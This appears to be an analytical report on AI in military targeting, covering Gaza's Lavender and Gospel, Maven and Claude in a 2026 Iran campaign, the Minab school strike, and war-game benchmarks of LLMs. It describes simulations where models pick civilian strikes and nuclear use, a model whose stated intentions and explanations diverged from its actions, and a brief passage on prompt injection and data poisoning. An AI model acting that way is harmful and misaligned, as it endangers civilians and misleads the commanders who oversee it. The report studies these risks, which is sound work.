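Israel's two best-known AI targeting systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which rates individuals on how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. No public account describes either as an LLM. Most public knowledge of how the military used them in the war that began in October 2023 comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Both investigations rely on Israeli intelligence personnel who spoke anonymously.

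Gospel mainly increased the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said before the war that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 fighting, a new system produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. People reviewed the recommendations, but a former officer told Abraham that there was no time to examine a target in depth, and that superiors judged the team by how many targets it generated.

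Abraham's April 2024 report on Lavender draws on interviews with six officers. By their account, the system learned which traits known militants shared, such as changing phones often or being in a chat group with another militant, and gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose the score above which a person counted as a target, and changed it when commanders wanted more targets. At one point the system had marked about 37,000 people.

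About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then approved it for general use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was male, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but it could not catch errors that officers said had occurred, such as marking a male police officer, a man with the same name as a militant, or a relative who had inherited a militant's phone.

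If the error rate of 10 percent held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. This estimate is rough because nobody has published the sample or the standard for judging whether someone was marked correctly, and the rate would have changed whenever officers moved the threshold. The military also did not attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

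Other human decisions determined how much harm a wrong score could do. The officers said commanders in the first weeks allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. They also described a separate tracking tool, Where's Daddy?, that alerted the military when a marked man entered his family home.

The Israeli military denies the central claims. It says it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It says analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and Israeli directives. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly agree with one another, but there are no public logs or documents to check them against. The two sides mainly dispute how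 analysts used Lavender. The rules could have required independent review even if that review lasted 20 seconds.

There is less evidence on language software in Israeli targeting. An Associated Press investigation in February 2025 reported that Israel made heavy use of commercial AI to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations. An officer recalled that the software mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip of a rocket-propelled grenade launcher. The error could have put people discussing payments on a target list. The person assigned to verify the translation missed it at first, and the officer caught it only by chance.

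### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, in what the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Both figures are official or press totals of targets hit, and no public breakdown shows how many targets software proposed, how many came from lists that analysts had drawn up over the years, and how many would have been struck without it.

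In the boldest official claim, Stanley testified that Maven and a companion data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the same testimony, Stanley says the time needed to synchronize targeting fell from weeks to hours. Neither claim specifies the start and end points of the period measured. A single step, such as listing the weapons within range of a target, could plausibly take seconds, but the whole process from a commander's guidance to a strike could not, because that would leave no time for the legal and intelligence checks that the Pentagon requires.

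Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that a "variety of advanced AI tools" was helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. He also said that humans make the final decisions to strike, as a moderator noted at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion of the war. This statement is consistent with everything else known about the campaign, but it doesn't cover what information those people had or how long they reviewed it.

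Unlike the earlier cases, this one involves a large language model. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) refers to reports that US forces used Anthropic's Claude through Maven. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* relays a *Wall Street Journal* account that the military used Anthropic's software to plan thousands of bombings, although the Pentagon had just announced a ban on the company. However, a source familiar with the arrangement told *The Independent* that Claude helps personnel get through large volumes of intelligence reports more quickly, and that people choose the targets.

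These two descriptions may well refer to the same work. A model that summarizes the reports on a thousand targets has helped to plan a thousand strikes, even if it never recommends one. Its summaries can also omit a crucial sentence, as in the example of the water tanker. But no public evidence shows how often Claude's summaries were wrong or how often anyone compared them with the original reports. Congress has known little more than the public. Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS, "I'm not looking for detail like that."

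Stanley's testimony also reports LLM use outside Maven, with 1.2 million users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform and more than 60,000 agents. Its examples are looking up the US Code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict, so the totals show how widely the department has adopted LLMs but do not measure their role in strikes.

The number of targets struck was a poor measure of success. O'Connor, citing Axios, writes that by July Cooper had told the White House and the Pentagon that the target list was mostly exhausted. In November Iran was still attacking US forces and the few tankers that risked using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven was never meant to choose the war's aims, so the stalemate isn't a failure of the software, but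 it does mean that the count of 13,000 targets is not evidence that commanders made better decisions.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall between the two appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016.

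The pattern of damage suggests that someone had selected the school building as a target and that the missile did not go astray. Human Rights Watch's *Annotated satellite image* (2026) marks at least eight impact sites in the compound, including the school. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) likewise presents the images as evidence of a precision strike on the military complex that included the school.

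Estimates of the death toll have varied. In March, NPR reported about 165 deaths; Livingstone, at least 168, with more than 100 of them under 12; and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, at least 175. Foreign reporters could not check these numbers freely. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) says the agency had no access to the site and that Iran must approve such visits. Later counts are lower and close together. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children.

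President Trump blamed Iran and suggested on March 9 that Iran might have Tomahawks. No US official has offered evidence that it does. Two days later, Turse reported that an early Pentagon inquiry had found an American "targeting error". The Pentagon has still not published its findings. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

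What is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials, who point to old information. Two sources told Reuters that outdated targeting data may have been to blame. The school's website had been online for years, so a simple search could have raised a doubt. In June, a news report that LampLighter (2026) reposted as *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* added that investigators had found that others missed an analyst's remark and that intelligence systems were not connected to one another. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays three sources' account that senior officers bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

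AI's role is much less clear. Suspicion first fell on Claude, but the Guardian's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* identifies Maven as the targeting system and traces the error to an outdated database. O'Connor's summary of the press reports lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with the outdated intelligence and the ignored warnings. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

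These accounts fit several different sequences of events. Analysts might have listed the building years ago, when it was still part of the base, and Maven might only have displayed the entry. Software might have moved the entry up a priority list or grouped it with the rest of the compound. An LLM might have summarized a file and left out the analyst's remark, though no official finding shows that one was used at that step. Or AI might have contributed only by speeding up the campaign. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that hundreds of locations were reportedly added to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, and that it was unclear whether the school was one of them. A larger list gives reviewers less time for each entry, whether a person or software wrote it.

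The Pentagon's records could show which of these possibilities is correct. If the entry was simply old, the military needs to date and re-verify the entries in its database. If software raised the entry's priority, testers need to find out why.

Armed forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American bombs destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old site. An intelligence officer tried to raise doubts about the target, but the bombers flew anyway. The Minab case is similar enough that its outcome alone doesn't show that AI failed. The similarity also suggests that a faster system will repeat such errors more quickly if it relies on the same databases.

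### What the cases can show about human control

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that investigates human rights questions but does not write legislation, held a hearing on the subject on September 16, 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

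The cases offer limited support for that warning. The commander at Barisha ordered the attack on the vehicle, Israeli officers approved the names Lavender produced, and by all official accounts a person made the final decision on each target in Iran. A rule that only required human approval would not have changed any of these outcomes. The approvers seem to have lacked different things in different cases. In Gaza, they had little time. In Minab, people somewhere in the system apparently had the right information, but it either did not reach those making the decision or did not affect what they decided.

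These cases don't show that human review is generally useless, because the public hears about a wrong target when civilians die and almost never when an analyst rejects one. If reviewers in the Iran campaign removed 500 bad entries from the target list and missed one school, their record would be very different than if they removed five and missed one. No armed force has published how many bad entries its reviewers removed. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often people catch the software's errors in war, or say whether automation bias affected any particular approval.

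None of the cases allows a clean comparison with similar strikes made without AI. In Somalia, the rules of engagement changed along with the software. In Gaza and Iran, the war, the policy on civilian deaths and the volume of targets all changed together. A fair test would compare the errors that investigators later found in strikes with and without AI support, made under the same rules and against similar targets. The Pentagon could try something close to this with its own files if it recorded which strikes used which tools, and the Senate's draft on record-keeping would help it do so. Outsiders cannot run such a test because that information is classified.

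Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks a decision afterward matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. The United States has a poor record of such checks. The second review of the Barisha attack remains unpublished. In July, nearly five months after Minab, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry had sat for months with a military command, and that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike.

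## Why must people supply most of the situational awareness?

To challenge a false assumption, a reviewer must know something about the situation that the software's output leaves out. Mica Endsley, an engineer who has studied how pilots and other operators keep track of events, divided this kind of knowledge into three levels. *AI Awareness* (2025), a review of related abilities in AI systems, calls her three-level model the de facto definition of situational awareness across fields.

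At the first level, a person perceives what is present; at the second, they understand what it means; and at the third, they project what will happen next. In the earlier truck example, a well-informed analyst perceives a truck in a street, understands that it is a water tanker, and projects that residents will gather around it when it stops. A mistake at one level leads to mistakes at the next. An analyst who takes the tanker for a launcher will expect it to fire and drive away, and won't expect a crowd.

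An LLM draws on different material at each level of situational awareness. For perception, it has only the text and images that people or other programs place in its input. Its training data may describe the region, but they predate the operation. An LLM agent can search for more information, but only in sources that someone has connected to it. For understanding, an LLM has broad general knowledge and any doctrine in its input. For projection, it has patterns from written accounts of similar situations.

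### Facts that never reach the model

Much of what a headquarters needs to know about its own side isn't in any shared database. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found it in slides, notebooks, spreadsheets that only one unit uses, and people's heads. Artillery units send logistics status reports that list how much ammunition they have, how fast they are using it and how much they will need over the next one to three days. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. If a battery reports 400 shells in the morning and fires 300 by noon, an LLM that reads the morning report at three o'clock will describe the battery as well supplied, though any soldier at the guns could correct it.

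In another of their examples, an air strike needs four cruise missiles of a particular type. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two each, and two pilots are free. The mission looks feasible, but the data don't show whether those pilots are currently qualified to use that missile, so someone has to call the squadron and ask.

A database could hold pilot qualifications, so this gap isn't permanent, but it has lasted a long time. In a strategy review twenty years ago, the Pentagon resolved to improve data sharing. It now shares intelligence and unit locations in near real time, but has made relatively little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, available truck drivers and aircrew qualifications. Units that own such data often hesitate to share it, partly because outsiders might misread it or find errors.

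Other facts are harder to enter in any database. A company commander may know that the troops have gone three nights without sleep and that one platoon no longer trusts its leader, but is unlikely to report the second fact. The higher commander's intent is also partly unwritten. An order to secure a road for aid convoys may not specify whether a day's delay is better than damaging the town's waterworks, because its writers didn't expect that choice. An LLM can guess the answer from the order's wording, but a staff officer can ask the commander, or may have heard the commander settle a similar question last week.

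Military vocabulary is a smaller obstacle than critics sometimes suggest. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, argued in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that general-purpose LLMs do not truly comprehend terms such as "destroy". In targeting, destroying a target means leaving it unable to perform its main function for the rest of the mission, not just damaging it. But a model can look up a definition. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) connected LLMs on an offline laptop to a Brazilian Air Force manual on identifying radars and other electronic equipment. On ten multiple-choice questions, their system matched four trained analysts' score of 8 out of 10, taking 7.1 minutes compared with the analysts' average of 26.5. The test is tiny, but the result is consistent with what LLMs generally do well. The manual doesn't include the function a particular bridge serves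 in this week's enemy plan, which a targeting officer has to know before deciding what would count as destroying it.

### Two versions of one target list

Planners have usually built the prioritized target list in spreadsheets and slides. Everyone is supposed to edit one master copy, but classification rules and poor communications often force headquarters to keep separate copies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that if one headquarters moves a target to the no-strike list while another keeps working from the old version, the second may attack civilians or even friendly troops.

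Suppose the target is a warehouse where the enemy has stored ammunition. At 0800 the air headquarters and an army corps both hold version 6 of the target list, which includes the warehouse. At 1400 the air headquarters learns that an aid agency has moved in. It puts the building on the no-strike list and issues version 7, which does not reach the corps. At 1600 a corps officer asks an LLM for a summary of the target, and the LLM describes a confirmed ammunition store with no restrictions on attack.

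The summary matches the model's input in every detail, so it isn't a hallucination. An officer who compares it with version 6 will find no mistake, and neither will a second LLM that reads the same file. Asking the first model how confident it is doesn't help either. The corps' files are the same whether version 6 is still current or version 7 has replaced it, so the model is equally likely to produce any given summary in either case. The officer therefore can't tell from the summary whether version 6 is still current. At best, the LLM can add the list's date and warn that it may be out of date, but that warning would be equally appropriate in both cases.

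A useful check needs information from outside the corps' files. The officer can call the headquarters that owns the list and ask for the current version number and whether anyone has changed the warehouse's entry. Calling a colleague who also holds version 6 would only repeat the error. If the two networks were connected, ordinary software could compare version numbers every minute, more reliably than a tired officer. The phone call matters when the networks aren't connected or when nobody has entered the change yet. For example, if the aid agency moved in at noon, both headquarters had the wrong list for two hours.

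An incomplete official record can make an LLM worse at noticing outdated information. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four models as checkers of answers that cited internet technical standards. Some answers cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The checkers saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some runs, they also saw a line from the official record of which standards had been replaced. When the record was correct, they caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it showed 24 outdated standards as still in force.

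| Model | Caught from the documents alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models were given the evidence but mostly followed the record. When warned that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma again caught most of the problems it had been missing, but the warning also brought back false alarms about documents that were still valid. In the warehouse case, an LLM that read recent reports of aid trucks at the gate might notice that they conflicted with the target list, but an official-looking entry with no restrictions could make it less likely to mention the conflict.

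### Inputs that keep changing

Even a correct target list goes out of date between the decision and the strike. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026) show in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* that if a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds after a delay Δ is at most e<sup>−λΔ</sup>, however fresh the information was when someone decided. If, for example, one percent of targets change status each day, the probability that a given target stays the same over the three-day air tasking cycle is e<sup>−0.03</sup>, or about 97 percent. On a list of 300 targets, about nine would change before the aircraft arrived.

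Merimi and colleagues tested whether LLMs would revise a decision in light of later news. In one set of 75 fictional decisions, later events made 48 wrong. Without the news, every model was right on only the 36 percent of decisions that didn't need to change. When the researchers supplied everything published in the meantime, GPT-6.1 Sol got all 75 right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 96 percent. This is good evidence that current models can use clear new information once they have it. Getting the information to them was harder. In another set, a search based on the text of the original decision found only 37.5 percent of the notices that used a different name for something the decision depended on, such as a local name for a restaurant's district. A report about a clinic may likewise use a local street name that isn't in the target folder.

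Models do much worse when they have to work out the current state from a long history than when they are told it. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested two models on logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between slots in a warehouse, with questions about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of output space on 9 others. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given a short statement of the current state instead of the log.

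The researchers traced similar errors in smaller models to the way an LLM weighs earlier parts of its input. In their simplified model of this process, the chance that the LLM copies a value is proportional to the attention that value receives. If a log contains four old positions for a unit and one current position, and all five receive equal attention, the LLM will give an old position 80 percent of the time. Headquarters could avoid much of this problem by having ordinary database software apply each update and giving the LLM only the result, but this works only for updates that arrive in a form the database can process.

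Many changes in a situation are only implied. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday scenarios in which a new fact implies that an old one no longer holds, as when a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2 percent overall. In the simpler scenarios, where the old and new facts concerned the same thing, it scored 92 percent when asked directly whether the old fact still held, but 30 percent when the question assumed the old fact, as in a request for a bicycle maintenance plan.

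Staff officers routinely ask questions of this second kind. For example, a request for the best weapon against the warehouse assumes that the warehouse is still a target. The result may not carry over exactly from personal chats to military files. Better software can also help. A prototype by the same researchers, which marks old facts as outdated when new ones arrive, raised a much weaker model's overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent.

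### Maps and terrain

Commanders and staffs also reason about space, such as which hill overlooks a road or how a river separates two units. Three benchmarks from July and August 2026 compared models with people on related skills. *Do Maps Still Matter for Machines* used maps that shade regions to show data, and the models had the most difficulty with the task that required combining information from across a whole map. *Show, Don't Tell* tested spatial skills from perception to interaction. *StateSight* gave models three tasks that required reconstructing spatial arrangements the images did not show directly.

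| Test | Model | Model's score (%) | People's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Maps Still Matter for Machines*, whole-map task | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69 | 93 |
| *Show, Don't Tell*, overall | GPT-5.4 | 61 | 88 |
| *StateSight*, three tasks | GPT-5.5 | 59, 33 and 28 | 81, 69 and 64 |

In *Show, Don't Tell*, the widest gap between people and the best model was 51 points, on questions about perspective. That is a worrying weakness for a staff that needs to know what the enemy can see from the opposite ridge. It matters less if an LLM agent can run mapping software, which has long calculated lines of sight from elevation data, and report the answer. Newer models may also have narrowed these gaps. An officer should still be wary of an LLM's reading of a photographed map or a hand-drawn overlay, because the software may have no data to calculate from.

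*Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 60 questions about the maps, orders and spreadsheets of a military training operation. Scores ranged from 21.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 58.3 percent for GPT-4o, but they are limited evidence of ability because each model had only ten steps in which to open files and answer, and wordier models often ran out. More usefully, the test showed that models often answered the easiest questions, which required only one source, from general knowledge without opening the file. GPT-4o scored 40 percent on these questions and 75 percent on the hardest. A human analyst can make the same mistake, but a supervisor can see whether the analyst has opened the map.

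### Contradictory reports and deception

In war, some reports are missing and others conflict. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 tactical scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with names removed, and scored nine models' decisions from 0 to 1. They then deleted part of each scenario or replaced part of it with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 on the complete scenarios. Its score fell to 0.74 when 40 percent of the information was missing, to 0.52 when 60 percent was missing, and to 0.48 when 40 percent was contradictory.

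The models' failures are more informative than their scores. Given contradictory reports, they tended to follow one and ignore the conflict. When information about terrain and civilians was missing but troop numbers remained, they often decided by comparing the numbers, and they did not ask for clarification. The benchmark doesn't show that officers would have done better, because no people took the test. The scorers were also LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6 itself, though they applied checklists written by military lawyers. But an officer in the field could gather more information before deciding. For example, an intelligence officer with two incompatible reports of a tank company's position can ask each observer how far away they were and what they actually saw, then send a drone.

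Deliberate deception is harder to detect because the false reports agree with each other. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used double agents, fake radio traffic and dummy equipment to persuade German intelligence that the main attack would come near Calais. Germany kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings. Software that combines sources would probably have treated the agreement as confirmation, as the German analysts did. An LLM can list deception as a possibility if someone asks, and this may be a good use for one. To test the possibility, someone has to collect information the enemy didn't expect them to look for, such as a photograph from an unusual angle or the answer to a question only a genuine agent could answer.

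AI gives an enemy new ways to deceive. An enemy who can alter a sensor feed or database can poison the data before a model reads it. An enemy who expects an LLM to read captured documents can plant instructions for the model in those documents, which is called prompt injection. Shah and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which, for every type of tool tested, LLM agents accepted corrupted outputs more than a third of the time and rarely warned the user about conflicting information.

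### What a combined picture adds

People working alone can also have an inaccurate picture. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without that information and mistook the building for one the Taliban held. Software that compared the aircraft's aim point with a current no-strike list might have prevented the attack. Connecting the data better is a more effective remedy for this kind of error than asking the crew to look more carefully.

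Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect similar benefits from a single shared store of information, which would reduce copying errors and eliminate competing versions. It could also help a commander see patterns that no single section would notice, such as fuel shortages in three units that all depend on the same damaged road. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, argue that faster movement and longer-range sensors and weapons have enlarged the area a staff must follow beyond what manual planning can handle. They propose using AI to combine video, speech, text and other data, but they don't test whether their design would help commanders understand the situation better. Their basic argument is still sound, because no staff can read everything that modern sensors produce.

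A wrong entry in a shared store reaches everyone at once and looks the same on every screen. When each headquarters keeps its own spreadsheet, a mistake may stay in one place, and someone may notice that two spreadsheets differ. This risk doesn't justify going back to separate spreadsheets, but it is a reason to keep the original reports and their dates beside the combined picture.

### Which parts software can carry

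Software can do most of the perception work that involves data already in the system, including collecting reports, recording their age, applying updates and comparing lists. Conventional programs should do this where exact rules exist, and LLMs can help with free text, for example by finding the sentence in a long report that contradicts a target entry. Software can also support part of the second level, understanding. *Temporal Narrative Monitoring in Dynamic Information Environments* (2026) describes a system that groups and summarizes public discussion with generative AI. It claims support for perception and understanding but not for projection.

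People have to provide what the data store lacks. Some of this is factual, such as the state of a unit or a pilot's qualifications, and people should have to supply less of it as the military digitizes its records. Even with excellent data, someone will still have to decide whether to believe a source, notice that an important report hasn't come, and order another look. Projection also relies heavily on people, because it depends on what the commander would accept and on an enemy who may change plans after guessing what the software predicts. Better models could suggest more of these doubts and checks, but resolving them would still require someone with firsthand knowledge who can be consulted.

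This limits how fast a headquarters can safely work. If all 20 people in a targeting cell did nothing but make ten-minute calls to verify entries, they could check 120 entries an hour. At the 18th Airborne Corps' goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, about seven in eight would depend on information that nobody in the cell had checked. The people making the calls also need enough direct contact with units and raw reports to know which entries look wrong, and they may lose that contact if they only monitor a screen.

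## How do language models behave when asked to choose targets or plans?

An LLM with accurate, current information can still give bad advice, because its recommendations also depend on how it balances civilian harm, risk and military gain, and its developers don't set that balance directly. Researchers therefore test models in invented crises and record which actions the models choose.

In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had LLMs run the governments of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are several generations old, so the study is now mostly of historical interest, though its design and code are still useful.

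### Civilian targets in simulated air wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts that design to study targeting. In each run, six copies of one LLM play six invented nations for 14 turns. One nation, Oceana, has just launched a surprise air and missile attack on a neighbor. Every turn, each nation picks up to three actions from a menu of 30, and a separately prompted model summarizes the consequences. Half of the actions are strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

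Drinkall ran the simulation 90 times, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Each model had ten runs set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

The main measure, the civilian target rate, is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per run. It can exceed one because a single run can include several such strikes. Drinkall also reports the share of runs with at least one civilian strike. A third measure assigns a simulated casualty value to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital, and averages these values.

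Suppose the nations hit an airbase, a bridge, a railway station and a hospital in one short run. Only the hospital counts as a civilian strike. The run's mean casualty value is (5 + 30 + 210) / 3, or about 82, which excludes the airbase because military targets have no casualty value. In a second run, the nations hit only two bridges. Across both runs, the civilian target rate is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and half the runs contain a civilian strike. If the first run had three hospital strikes, the rate would be 1.5, but the share of runs with a civilian strike would still be half.

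| Model | Civilian strikes per run | Runs with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per run | Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 66.7% | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About a third | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 16.7% | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Across the three models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, and the share of turns with civilian strikes rose from 2.5 percent to 25.3 percent. The region made little difference to civilian targeting. The estimates are rough because each model had only 30 runs, and the only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes is between Llama and Gemini.

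Choosing a civilian target conflicts with the principle of distinction, while a dual-use target can be lawful if it qualifies as a military objective. Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns could take 252 actions in a run, so Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes are about one in 73 possible actions, and Gemini's 0.90 about one in 280. Although these fractions are small, a staff officer who suggested bombing a school or a hospital once in every 73 recommendations would soon be removed from the job.

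The menu clearly identified what each of these strikes would hit. It described the hospital strike, for example, as destroying a medical complex and ending emergency care for the area. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model will select an openly unlawful option that any military lawyer would reject on sight. It does not test for the kind of error that probably occurred at Minab, where the target looked lawful in the file.

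The prompts also influenced the models' choices. They included an instruction to treat decisions as having real consequences for human lives, but no rules of engagement. They described a country, Oceana, that regards most diplomacy as stalling and military dominance as the clearest path to security. Drinkall accepts that the models may have been encouraged to act aggressively because 15 of the 30 available actions were strikes.

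The casualty values are useful only for comparing models. Each is the average death toll of three of the deadliest recorded attacks on that type of target in the past decade. The value for a hospital, 210, comes from attacks that killed 471, 100 and 60 people, so using the median would have more than halved it. The rise over time is also hard to interpret. The models might behave worse in long sessions, or they might be responding to a war that their own copies were escalating.

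Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages don't describe current systems. The focus on legal limits is still unusual. Li and colleagues point out that most evaluations of military LLMs have scored tactical success, and that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground can favor wars of attrition. Two large studies from 2026 use newer models, but they examine nuclear crises and policy, not the selection of air strike targets.

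### Rival leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

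Each model played one side in 12 games against the other two models and both sides in one game against itself, for a total of 14 sides. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons when playing 12 of its 14 sides, Gemini 11 and GPT-5.2 nine. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because the game randomly escalated some actions to simulate accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing.

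GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and used tactical nuclear weapons as one of the six sides it played. In scenarios with a deadline, it won six of eight games and used the weapons every time. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

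The game's scoring rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession would therefore usually lose territory, which helps explain why opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. The prompts also encouraged escalation by giving one leader a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

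Payne concludes that the taboo on nuclear use did little to restrain the models. That may be true, but no people played the game for comparison, and a person trying to win it might also have used nuclear weapons. The results are stronger evidence that a model that seems restrained in one scenario can become aggressive in another. This matters in a headquarters because nearly every task there has a deadline.

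The models' forecasts are closer to staff work than their nuclear choices are. GPT-5.2's forecasts tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, so its errors weren't all hawkish. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly announced stronger action than it took. Gemini noted this pattern and forecast a conventional offensive for the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and a simulated accident turned them into all-out war. Gemini had described GPT-5.2's past behavior accurately, but the approaching deadline had made that behavior a poor guide. An intelligence officer can make the same mistake, so an LLM's forecast should come with the assumptions that, if false, would make it wrong.

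GPT-5.2's explanations did not always match its actions. In the games without deadlines, it often wrote that its position was getting worse and that opponents were exploiting its restraint, but continued to act as before. A commander reading that analysis might have expected a different recommendation.

### Different answers to the same crisis

An LLM may give a commander different advice if asked the same question again. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues let models answer in their own words and found that the models' decisions changed when the prompt was reworded and when the same prompt was rerun.

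Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested newer models on a much larger scale. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and at Scale AI, which Drinkall lists as a partner in Pentagon projects to build LLM planning tools. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, with the options in a random order each time, for a total of 380,560 answers.

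Half of the scenarios concern escalation, with options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. In these scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 percent (ERNIE 4.5) and 23 percent (GLM-4.7) of their answers. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

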